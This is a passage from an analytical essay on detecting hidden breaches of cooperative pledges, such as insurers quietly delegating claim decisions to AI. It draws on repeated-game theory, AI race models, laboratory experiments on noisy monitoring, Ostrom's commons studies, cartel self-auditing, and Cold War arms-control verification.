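Two remedies restore the missing information. In the first, partners recognise each other and can gossip about everyone else's standing, so the community's information grows with its size. Wolitzky reports that cooperation then becomes possible again under mild conditions. In the second, from Kandori's paper, each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates according to the member's conduct. Labels are closer to what a norm on AI delegation could use, since doctors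 already hold licences that a board can withdraw, but somebody would still have to find out who read the files.

### When the gain grows

Any of these arrangements can fail later if the gain grows. The necessary q is proportional to g, so the inspector who had to check 10,000 employers per period to deter a gain of 1.8 would have to check 20,000 to deter a gain of 3.6.

Cheaper AI raises g only up to a point, because an insurer that replaces a reviewer with free software saves only what the reviewer cost. Better AI has no such limit. If software decides faster or more accurately than people, a firm that delegates may also win customers from rivals that do not. How many it can win may depend on the number of rivals. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn that their positive result fails in price competition where the market grows with the number of firms and the firm with the lowest price takes all of it.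 Adding firms then increases both the amount of information needed and the gain from defecting, so inspecting a constant share is no longer enough.

Improvement also weakens the penalty. In the condition that Wolitzky gives for perfect monitoring, what deters a defector is the difference between the payoff from cooperating and the payoff after cooperation breaks down. The insurers' table set the second payoff at 0. Call it u instead, and the condition becomes

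g ≤ δq(1 − u)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and q = 1/3, the largest gain the insurers can deter is 3 when u = 0 and 1.5 when u = 0.5. If AI improves until u reaches 1, the pledge no longer benefits either insurer.

Nothing in this process makes q rise to compensate, and q might even fall if the software's letters come to read more like a doctor's. So a norm that holds today could break even if the parties' honesty and the inspector's budget stay the same.

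### When visibility weakens restraint

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which more information can hurt, whereas so far it has always helped. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Every team gets 0 in a disaster, so when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

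Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts safety whenever a rival is close behind. When enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, though ignorance of all capabilities is safer still. Adding teams also usually increases the danger.

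The model assumes that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins, and finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive. In its main illustration, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The paper's chosen example, which illustrates the model but does not test it, is the missile race of the 1950s. The United States built up rapidly because it wrongly believed it was far behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

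Both models concern knowledge of a rival's strength, not of whether the rival has broken a promise, and neither gives players a later round in which to punish a breach. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it when they were behind. These patterns came from exploratory analyses, and the experiment had no comparison group that could not see the opponent's moves. Players in a repeated game also punish a breach by committing one themselves, so the unsafe choices that followed an opponent's unsafe choice do not alone show that visibility did harm.

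Even in repeated games, some information mainly helps cheaters. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, study firms that agree to stay out of each other's home markets. An intrusion is easy to notice, so detailed figures on rivals' sales add little to monitoring, but a firm can use them to see when an intrusion would be most profitable. Members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so they all saw only the total. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, describe a bidding ring that hid the winning bid from the members chosen to lose when it feared defection, which made the bid harder to undercut.

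However, Kandori showed that greater precision can never hurt if all signals are public and the players condition their behaviour only on those signals, because they can agree to ignore the extra detail. An agreement to ignore information can't bind a firm that learns it privately. For the insurers' pledge, this favours publishing whether each company's doctors read the files, but not the size of its backlog or how much it would save by delegating.

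## What happens in experiments when people see each other's choices imperfectly?

In a laboratory, researchers can set the discount factor and the odds that a player will notice a breach, neither of which anyone knows for real insurers and their rivals. Volunteers, usually students, play the prisoner's dilemma for money, and each game ends at random. If every round has a 10% chance of being the last, the future counts as much as it would with δ = 0.9. The researchers also control what each player learns about the other's choices. Such experiments can show whether people reason as the theory assumes, but not whether a company would behave like a student with $30 at stake.

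### Pairs who give each other the benefit of the doubt

The insurers' dilemma borrows its payoff table from Aoyagi and colleagues, who had 206 people play such games at New York University, with g and ℓ both about 0.36. Some players saw their partner's choices exactly, while the rest saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring both partners saw both signals, and under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other's choice.

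In the last four games of each session, players cooperated in 46% of rounds under perfect monitoring, 58% under public monitoring and 46% under private monitoring. The first-round rates were 65%, 73% and 61%. Over all rounds, the cooperation rate under private monitoring did not differ significantly from the rate under either of the other two conditions.

Players coped with the noise by becoming more lenient. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal, they cooperated again 41% of the time under perfect monitoring, 55% under public and 47% under private. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated that under private monitoring, about a fifth of players kept a running tally of good and bad signals, and about a tenth waited for three bad signals in a row before giving up on their partner. In the published version, they conclude that such changes in strategy reduced the effect of noise.

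This counts against a simple reading of the theory, in which players dismiss every bad private signal as an error and therefore all defect. Since 39% of players defected in the first round, a bad signal in that round was correct about 85% of the time, so it made sense to react to it. The theory's more elaborate solutions did not fit well either. In the simplest equilibrium that keeps both players indifferent, players respond least to signals when monitoring is perfect, but the players in the experiment responded most in that case.

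Real insurers would be in a worse position than these players because their signals about each other would be much less accurate, and nobody would tell them afterwards what the others had actually chosen. The players saw the full record of both sides' choices after each game, so they could learn how far to trust a bad signal.

The payoffs also favored cooperation, which cost a player 0.36 and gave the partner 1.36. Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Private Monitoring Revisited*, tested several sets of payoffs and found that public signals produced more cooperation than private ones only when cooperating cost a lot relative to its benefit. A pledge may therefore need public evidence more when keeping it requires a larger sacrifice.

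### How much noise is too much

An error rate of 10% is mild. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, varied the noise much more widely with 240 people. Both partners saw a single number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. The researchers added a random error to it. Payoffs here run from 0 for constant mutual defection to 1 for constant mutual cooperation, and the third column gives the most that theory allows partners who play alike and act only on the shared number:

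| Condition | Typical size of error | Theoretical maximum | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Low noise | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium noise | 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High noise | 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | – | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | – | 0 | 0.42 |

Cooperation fell steadily as the noise rose, as the theory predicts. But people cooperated less than they could have when the signal was good, and more than the theoretical maximum when it was poor.

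The steady decline may be specific to signals that combine everyone's choices into a single number, which can't show who defected. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that two experiments with separate signals about each player found no loss of earnings from mild noise.

Heavy noise also reduces cooperation when each player sees a separate signal. The survey describes an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which each player privately saw a signal of the other's choice that was 90% or 60% accurate. First-round cooperation was 78% with the better signal and 44% with the worse one. According to the survey, 44% is about the level expected from strangers who meet once. In a much smaller study of 16 people, Feinberg and Snyder occasionally altered the payoffs that players saw. Cooperation was 68% when the researchers disclosed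 the alterations afterwards and 21% when they did not.

In an experiment by Fehrler and coauthors, when players saw each other's choices imperfectly, cooperation was stable only if they could communicate before every round. The players told each other what they had privately seen, much as the lysine producers shared their sales figures. Competing firms that did this might face antitrust scrutiny.

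### What a larger gain does

The best evidence on the effect of g comes from Dal Bó and Fréchette, who pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 experiments with perfect monitoring. Raising g by 1 lowered the chance that a player would cooperate in the opening round by about 8 percentage points in the first game and 16 points in the fifteenth, so people became more sensitive to the gain with experience.

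In the experiments with δ = 0.9, 87% of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game when g was 0.33, 70% when it was 1 and 30% when it was 2.57. Under the formula g/(1 + g), cooperation was possible in all three cases, since even the largest gain required a δ of only 0.72. But ℓ rose along with g, so the drop in cooperation may not be due to g alone.

That matters because ℓ has an effect of its own. The formula leaves it out, since a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no need to worry about cooperating alone. Real players do worry. Suppose a partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. Cooperating with such a partner pays only if

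δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

With g and ℓ both equal to 1, the stricter condition raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.67. In the seventh game, 56% of players cooperated in the first round where this condition held, compared with 16% where it failed. Still, most players defected in some experiments that met the condition. Similarly, a pledge among insurers to keep paying for doctors could fail because each fears being the only one to keep it, even if every insurer would keep it if sure that the others would.

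### Larger groups and changing partners

Pairs who stay together can punish each other directly. Duffy and Ochs, whose experiment the survey reanalyses, compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 whose members got a random, anonymous partner each round. In theory, the threat of defection spreading through the group could have sustained cooperation in both groups. But cooperation in both soon fell to the level expected of strangers who meet once, while it rose slightly in the fixed pairs.

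Camera and Casari had more success with groups of four, which sustained cooperation, although a group of 14 did worse. But g was only a third, and a later analysis estimated that about a third of the players cooperated whatever happened, out of generosity rather than because of enforcement.

The same researchers varied what the groups of four could see. Showing everyone's choices had significantly raised cooperation by the last game only when the choices came with names. People used the names to treat strangers according to their records. In the second round, 89% cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with somebody else, against 62% with one who had defected. They reacted more strongly to their own experience, as 96% cooperated with a partner who had just cooperated with them, against 40% with one who had just defected on them.

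Someone has to supply such records. In Kamei and Nesterov's (2020) *Endogenous Monitoring through Gossiping in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, players could report what their partners had done, and most did. But these players had seen the choices they reported, whereas a patient who receives a denial letter hasn't seen whether the decision was handed to AI.

### Punishing on bad evidence

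In the games described so far, players could punish only by withdrawing their cooperation. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, let players penalize a specific person and gave them unreliable evidence of each other's choices.

In one experiment, 339 students at the University of New South Wales played in groups of three that stayed together for 50 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 points and either kept them all or contributed them all to a group account. Each contribution paid 10 points to every member, so each player earned 30 points if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did. The members then saw a record of who had contributed. In about half the groups, the record was accurate. In the others, each contributor had a 10% chance of appearing as a free-rider, but free-riders never appeared as contributors.

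Some groups had no means of punishment. In others, a player could give up one point to take three from another member, or six in the severe version. The averages per round were:

| | Contribution, accurate record | Net profit, accurate record | Contribution, noisy record | Net profit, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
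| Severe punishment | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

With ordinary punishment and a noisy record, players earned an average of 19.10 points per round, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Contributions added about 4.8 points per player each round, and punishment destroyed about 5.7. The fall from 23.66 to 19.10 is statistically solid. The evidence is weaker that players earned less than the 22.02 points they got without punishment, because that difference is significant in the paper's regressions but not in a simpler test of group averages.

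Unfair punishment explains part of the loss. Free-riders who received a penalty became more likely to contribute in the next round, but contributors who received one became less likely to. Noise created many more occasions for contributors to be punished, because when all three members contribute, the record wrongly shows at least one of them as a free-rider in 27% of rounds. A penalty discouraged contributors less if the record had been wrong than if the others had punished them despite a correct record, though on balance they still contributed less afterwards.

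Severe punishment changed this mainly through deterrence. Contributions rose to 16.04 despite the noise, and members spent less than half as many points on punishing each other. Net profit recovered to roughly its level without any punishment. But when more people comply, a larger share of the accusations are false. The contribution rates imply that about 8% of the apparent free-riders were innocent under ordinary punishment and 29% under severe punishment. If a regulator's heavy fines deterred violations, a larger share of its accusations would also be false.

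In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), people punished more when they knew the evidence was poor, although the researchers had expected them to hold back. The experiment used a similar game, played for ten rounds by 192 people in groups of four. Each player saw signals about the others' contributions that were 100%, 90% or 50% accurate, and a wrong signal was a random number. Players used 13% of their opportunities to punish when the signals were fully accurate, 17.5% at 90% accuracy and 25% at 50%. Each penalty was somewhat milder when the signals were poor, but total punishment still rose.

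When what people saw of each other's choices was only 50% accurate, groups that could punish earned 31.2 per round and groups that could not earned 35.3. They would have earned 30 with no cooperation at all. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that where evidence is weak, the law should demand a high standard of proof or do without sanctions. They also reject mild penalties for doubtful cases. Ambrus and Greiner's results are consistent with this, since the intermediate penalty did worst under noise.

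The earnings figures can't be carried over to regulators, because punishment in these games destroys money whereas a fine transfers it, and because a regulator can hear a defence before deciding. The resentment of the wrongly accused is more likely to carry over. An insurer that had paid for careful reviews and was fined anyway might well stop paying for them.

### Paying for better evidence

These players could not check what they had seen, but the 240 people in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2019) could. They began with signals about each other's choices that were 50% accurate, and before each round they could pay to raise the accuracy to 75% or 100%. Full accuracy cost 0.4 units out of a budget of 22 in some groups and 2 units in others.

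Almost everyone bought either certainty about others' choices or no information at all, and people bought about twice as much information when it was cheap. Those who had not checked punished someone in 14% of rounds, compared with 45% for those who had. So players in the earlier experiments probably cared whether they punished the wrong person.

Groups that always checked earned about 44 percentage points more of the possible gain from cooperation than groups that never checked. The groups chose how much to check, however, so other differences between them may have contributed. Within a group, members who checked tended to earn less than the rest, which gives everyone a reason to leave the checking to others. When members could see who had paid to check, they contributed more when others checked more, so the prospect of being checked affected contributions before any penalty was imposed.

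These results depended on the researchers being able to sell participants accurate information about each other's choices, but nobody can sell an insurer's rival a fully accurate record of whether the insurer's doctors thought about the files.

### When the guilty look innocent

In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, noise can make a contributor look like a free-rider, but never the other way round. In the notation used for the insurers, q is 1 and f is 0.1. Hidden delegation usually goes undetected, so q is low, and f is also low as long as nobody is looking for delegation. The experiment is therefore a warning for a regulator that begins to act on weak clues, such as unusually fast decisions, but we can learn little from it about a norm that nobody polices.

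Experiments with errors in both directions come closer to a practice that goes unnoticed for ten years, but still fall far short. A defection appeared as cooperation 10% of the time in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment and 40% of the time with Matsushima and Toyama's less accurate signal. In Grechenig and colleagues' noisiest condition, half of the signals were wrong. A computer added the errors in all of these experiments, and players could do nothing to hide a defection, whereas firms can hide theirs, as Stigler's price-cutters did.

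Only Aoyagi and Fréchette tested complete invisibility. In their no-signal condition, partners stayed together for the whole game but learned nothing about each other's choices during it. Their payoff of 0.27 was the lowest of any condition, below even the 0.42 of people who met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done. The payoff was still well above zero, so some players kept cooperating when no partner could have caught them defecting. But they gave up little by cooperating, since g was only a third, and no competitor was using the savings from defection to take their customers.

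## How do villages, irrigators and cartels catch their own rule-breakers?

Partners in the no-signal experiment had no way to learn each other's choices. But villages and cartels write their own rules, so they can choose ones that make a breach easy to notice.

The classic study of how communities do this is Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). Ostrom, a political scientist, studied common-pool resources such as pastures, forests and irrigation canals. It is hard to keep people away from them, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Each user gains by taking a little extra, much as each insurer gains by delegating. Many scholars had concluded that only private owners or a government could prevent ruin. Ostrom described Swiss, Japanese, Spanish and Philippine communities that had enforced their own rules for generations, in one case for at least 550 years. She drew eight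 "design principles" from them:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions and link what people take to what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its circumstances.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
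7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small groups operate within bigger ones.

Ostrom called the list speculative. The fourth and fifth principles matter most for hidden breaches.

### How a canal supplies its own monitors

Around the Spanish city of Valencia, small farms draw water from canals fed by the Turia river. Water is usually scarce, so the branch canals take turns, and the farmers along each branch take water in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. The next farmer cannot know exactly when his neighbour will finish. If his own gate is shut when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round, so he works in the fields near the canal. From there he can see his neighbour's gate, and he has good reason to watch it, because any water his neighbour wastes delays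 his own turn.

The farmer waiting for his turn is there to look after his own crops, but his presence discourages his neighbour from taking too long, and the neighbour's presence stops him from starting early. Monitoring is a by-product of the rule about turns, so neither farmer has to do anything extra. By contrast, in the experiment where players could buy information about each other, those who bought it tended to earn less than the rest of their group.

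The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals, and they watch the ditch-riders too. An elected official called the syndic supervises the patrols. He must farm land on the canal, and he can lose his job if he shares out the water unfairly. On Thursdays the syndics hold court outside the cathedral, hearing complaints in front of onlookers and without lawyers. A syndic doesn't judge disputes about his own canal.

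Castellón had a similar system, and its surviving books of fines list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and the accuser received a third of each fine. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water. The roughly 200 recorded thefts a year were 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. She allows that the true rate may have been up to four times as high. If guards and neighbours had caught only one theft in twenty, the true rate would have been 16%. The low estimate is plausible mainly because somebody with an interest in the water was usually nearby.

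The three Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, drawing on research by Margaret McKean, made rule-breaking easy to spot by closing their common mountain land except on set days. Anyone on the mountain on a closed day was breaking the rules, so a patrol did not need to work out whether somebody had cut more than his share of grass. Most of the villages hired "detectives" who rode out daily in pairs and could keep the cash and sake they demanded from offenders.

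### Why the first fine is small

Castellón's rules allowed high fines, but the fines actually charged were a few pennies at most. In Japanese villages, an occasional offender might only have to give the detective some sake. More serious offenders paid rising fines to recover their tools and horses, and in the worst cases the village banished them.

Penalties that start small make sense when a breach may be a mistake or an act of desperation. Suppose that guards record a breach by an honest irrigator in 2% of rotations, because he misjudged his turn or was about to lose a crop, and by a habitual thief in 20%. Over a year of 25 rotations, a heavy fine for the first recorded breach would fall on about 40% of honest irrigators and nearly all thieves. If the heavy fine came only with the third, it would fall on about 1% of honest irrigators and still catch 90% of thieves. Castellón's books suggest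 that most offenders broke the rules only occasionally. About two thirds of the people fined in a year appeared only once, and roughly 4% more than five times.

Ostrom adds that a large fine for someone who usually complies breeds resentment and may make him less willing to comply later. Contributors in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment reacted this way when other players punished them. But in that experiment severe penalties worked better than ordinary ones when the evidence was unreliable, which seems to count against starting small. Small first fines may suit doubts about motive better than doubts about the facts. The players' record could wrongly show a contributor as a free-rider, whereas a detective who finds a man cutting grass on a closed mountain knows what he did, though perhaps not why.

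People also learn from monitoring and fines how many others comply. A farmer who watches the canal and sees no theft learns that he is not the only one keeping the rules, and one who gets caught learns that others in his place would probably be caught too. In Ostrom's account, users need this information because each makes a conditional promise to follow the rules, except in dire emergencies, as long as most others do. She points out that models in which one breach ends all cooperation assume users already have this information, and that she had never come across a community that behaved that way.

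Some of the communities she studied tolerated a great deal of rule-breaking. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village was secretly taking wood, and almost everyone knew it. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass, and the forest survived. In the village of Shiwa, by contrast, a severe drought increased the gain from breaking a dike, which could save one farmer's crop and ruin others. The villagers made detection more likely by having all the men patrol the dikes together every night, so that each could watch the rest.

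### Tests beyond the original cases

Ostrom derived the principles from institutions that had lasted, so they needed testing on failures as well. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies and coded 77 separate cases. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed, leaving blanks where the original account was unclear. The last column measures the strength of the association, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match:

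| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |

Of all the principles, accountable monitoring had the strongest association, though this rests on only ten cases without it. In one forest in Nepal, users hired and paid two guards and supervised their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards, users had no oversight of them, and people were cutting too much timber by the end of the study.

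The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker, and writing them down is not enough. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had such penalties on paper, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. Some critics argue that close-knit communities do not need sanctions. In one Zimbabwean district, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water.

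These figures don't show that monitoring caused the success. Most of the studies set out to evaluate Ostrom's principles, so researchers may have looked harder for them in places that were doing well. The condition of a resource can also affect whether people monitor it. A study of 95 Indian forests, which Cox and colleagues discuss, found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

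Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, dealt with this problem by assigning monitoring at random. In coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, they introduced it in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Local people were trained and paid to observe a forest or water source and report to their neighbours, usually for about a year. Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's satisfaction and knowledge.

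Purohit reports, in a research brief on the trials with the same title, that the effects were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's norms about protecting the resource, which strengthened in Liberia and weakened in Peru. The shared programme included no new penalties, so the trials tested monitoring alone. A year is also too short to show whether the practice would last.

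In five countries, at least 80% of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where the resource was groundwater. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* notes that groundwater is hard to monitor and measure, and finds that communities were less likely to take part when organising people was costly. Purohit also mentions instruments that did not work everywhere and partner organisations with little local presence. Costa Rica's communities did monitor groundwater, so communities can monitor a resource they can't see, but doing so probably depends more on equipment and outside help.

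Monitoring also needs people who are willing to act on what they see. Rustagi studied forest commons in Ethiopia in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital* and concluded that success required both formal rules and civic-minded members who enforced them. The benefits appeared in young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not in conifers, which cattle avoid. If better soil or rainfall explained the benefits, the conifers should have gained too.

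### Cartels that audit themselves

Cartel members cannot watch each other the way irrigators at a canal can. Makers of lysine and citric acid negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers, so no member could see what another charged or how much it sold. Harrington and Skrzypacz describe how these cartels produced the evidence they lacked. An Ajinomoto executive collected the lysine producers' reports and turned them into "scorecards" for quarterly meetings. The five citric acid producers reported every month to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, and Swiss auditors checked the figures. The vitamin makers compared their market shares with their quotas each quarter.

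A citric acid producer that sold more than its share had to buy from producers that had sold less than theirs in the following year. At a meeting in November 1991, the cartel decided that Haarmann & Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. These purchases resemble graduated sanctions, since they cost a firm more the further it exceeded its share. They also compensated the firms that had lost sales.

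A firm that cheats its cartel wants to report too few sales, and an auditor will struggle to catch it because no document can prove that a firm made no other sales. An auditor can easily catch a firm that reports too many, because it will have no invoices for the extra ones. An insurer that delegates decisions to software has the same advantage as the firm that underreports, since nobody can easily prove that software did not settle a decision.

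Harrington and Skrzypacz show how a cartel can still make honest sales reports more profitable than false ones. Members add up all reported sales, and the lower the total, the more likely they are to abandon the cartel. A firm that hides 1,000 tons avoids the payment on them but puts its share of the cartel's future profits at greater risk. The scheme works only if members know roughly what the total should be. In a simple version of the model, demand is equally likely to take any value within a range, and the highest value must be less than n/(n − 2) times the lowest, where n is the number of firms. The highest can therefore be up to about 67% above the lowest with five firms but only about 2% above it with 100, so a large cartel could tolerate very little unexpected variation in demand. Insurers that pooled reports of carefully reviewed denials would not have even a rough idea of what the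 total should be.

Cheating ends fewer cartels than Stigler's analysis might suggest. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) concluded from earlier research that it breaks them up only occasionally, and that new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions change are bigger problems. Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), analysed how long 81 international cartels lasted, separating those that antitrust authorities ended from those that collapsed through defection, quarrels or new entrants. The third of cartels that compensated members when sales departed from the agreed shares were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse.

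Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish. The sample also includes only cartels that American or European authorities eventually caught. Even so, the result fits the theory that a payment between members wastes less than a punishment that hurts everyone. Patience mattered too, in that members close to bankruptcy could not keep colluding. However, changes in market interest rates seemed to make no difference to cartels that were otherwise stable.

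The lysine cartel's internal checks did not protect it from an insider, Mark Whitacre of Archer Daniels Midland, who cooperated with the FBI. The cartel broke up in 1995.

Quebec's maple syrup federation can police its thousands of producers openly, seizing syrup or even farms, which a secret cartel could not do. Syrup also makes cheating easier to detect, because anyone who sells large amounts on the side has to store it, move it and find a buyer, and somebody may notice at any of these steps.

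### Who stands next in line when AI decides?

A pledge among insurers to keep doctors in charge of claim decisions could meet several of Ostrom's conditions. Membership would be clear, the companies could help write the rules, and a regulator could start with small fines. But nobody would be in the position of the waiting farmer. A doctor who signs a denial without reading the file takes nothing from the next person in the queue, whose claim may even move faster, and a rival insurer loses nothing it could see.

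The person best placed to see a theft on a canal is usually the one who loses by it. In health insurance, the patient who loses by a denial sees only a letter, and the doctor's colleagues, who can see the denial totals, lose nothing. The lysine cartel's scorecards went to rivals who wanted to catch cheats, whereas Cigna's scorecards of denials went to people who worked for Cigna. Cigna's case is closer to that of the Nepalese forest whose users did not supervise the guards.

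Graduated sanctions would not work well with so little monitoring. They distinguish mistakes from habits by counting repeated breaches, which requires catching habitual offenders several times. An insurer that outsiders catch once in ten years would pay only the small first fine. The regulator would have to choose between a penalty too small to deter and a heavy one that may punish an honest mistake.

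In some settings, the people who work with a decision-maker can see signs that the decision was left to AI. On a hiring panel that discusses each candidate, a recruiter who has read only the software's ranking may struggle to answer a colleague's question about the application. A treating doctor who phones the insurer's reviewer can hear whether the reviewer knows the case. Like the waiting farmer, the colleague and the doctor notice in the course of their own work and have a reason to care. But a recruiter or reviewer with a good summary from the software could get through a short conversation undetected.

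Appeal bodies see many more decisions, though less of each one. Cigna expected 5% of PXDX denials to lead to appeals. At that rate, its 300,000 denials in two months would have produced 15,000 appeals. Someone reading them together could have noticed the same wording used for very different patients. But patients such as Van Terheyden appeal to the insurer first, so most of that evidence stays with the company under suspicion. An independent reviewer sees only the cases of patients who appeal again.

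An organisation could also make one person's work depend on another's, as a farmer depends on the water his neighbour leaves. For example, it might require a second doctor to take over some cases using only the first doctor's written reasons. The second doctor would notice if those reasons were missing or made no sense. This would reveal delegation only as long as the software could not write equally good reasons.

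## Can states check promises to keep humans in charge of weapons?

An army cannot make its rival's officers explain their decisions, and no court can order either side to hand over its files. A state may also lose a war if it keeps a promise that its enemy breaks. Governments have nevertheless limited some weapons for more than a century, and their record shows which breaches outsiders noticed and which they missed.

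### Two agreements from 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their land-based launchers for long-range missiles as part of the SALT I agreements. Instead of sending inspectors, each side photographed the other's missile silos from satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or conceal launchers from them. A silo is a concrete shaft that takes months to build and then stays where it is. Similar talks had failed in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to better satellites.

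A month before SALT I, the same two countries had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had no inspectors either, but satellites were little help in checking compliance, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for bombs. The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing and placed much of the work under Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

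In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected weapons work, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outside scientists disagreed about whom to believe. The decisive evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders about it in private, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

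The convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. By the earlier formula for slow detection, with δ = 0.9 per year, exposure after 14 years deters a violation only if the gain from it is below about 0.26. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme and could have revealed it, but talking to foreigners was dangerous for them.

### How much inspection a state can afford

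Inspectors might have found the Soviet programme sooner. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely let inspectors in because an inspection that reveals enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that helps the inspectors' side in a war. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches it. The programme succeeds in any period with probability λ, and a finished weapon reveals itself. The watching state notices an unfinished programme with probability τ. Let G be what the builder gains from having the weapon instead of getting caught. Let S be what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Ignoring the cost of the programme, the builder keeps the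 agreement if

λ + (1 − λ)τ ≥ λG/S.

The left-hand side is the chance per period that the cheating is discovered. If G is four times S, τ must be at least one third when the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and at least three quarters when that chance is 20%.

The need for secrecy puts an upper limit on τ. Closer inspection gives the watching state more military information, and at some point that state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. If that point comes when τ reaches one half, the two states can ban the slower programme but not the faster one. If inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating, the model would always allow an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state whose cheating was detected immediately would end up no better off than with no agreement.

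In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, the United States wanted proof after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

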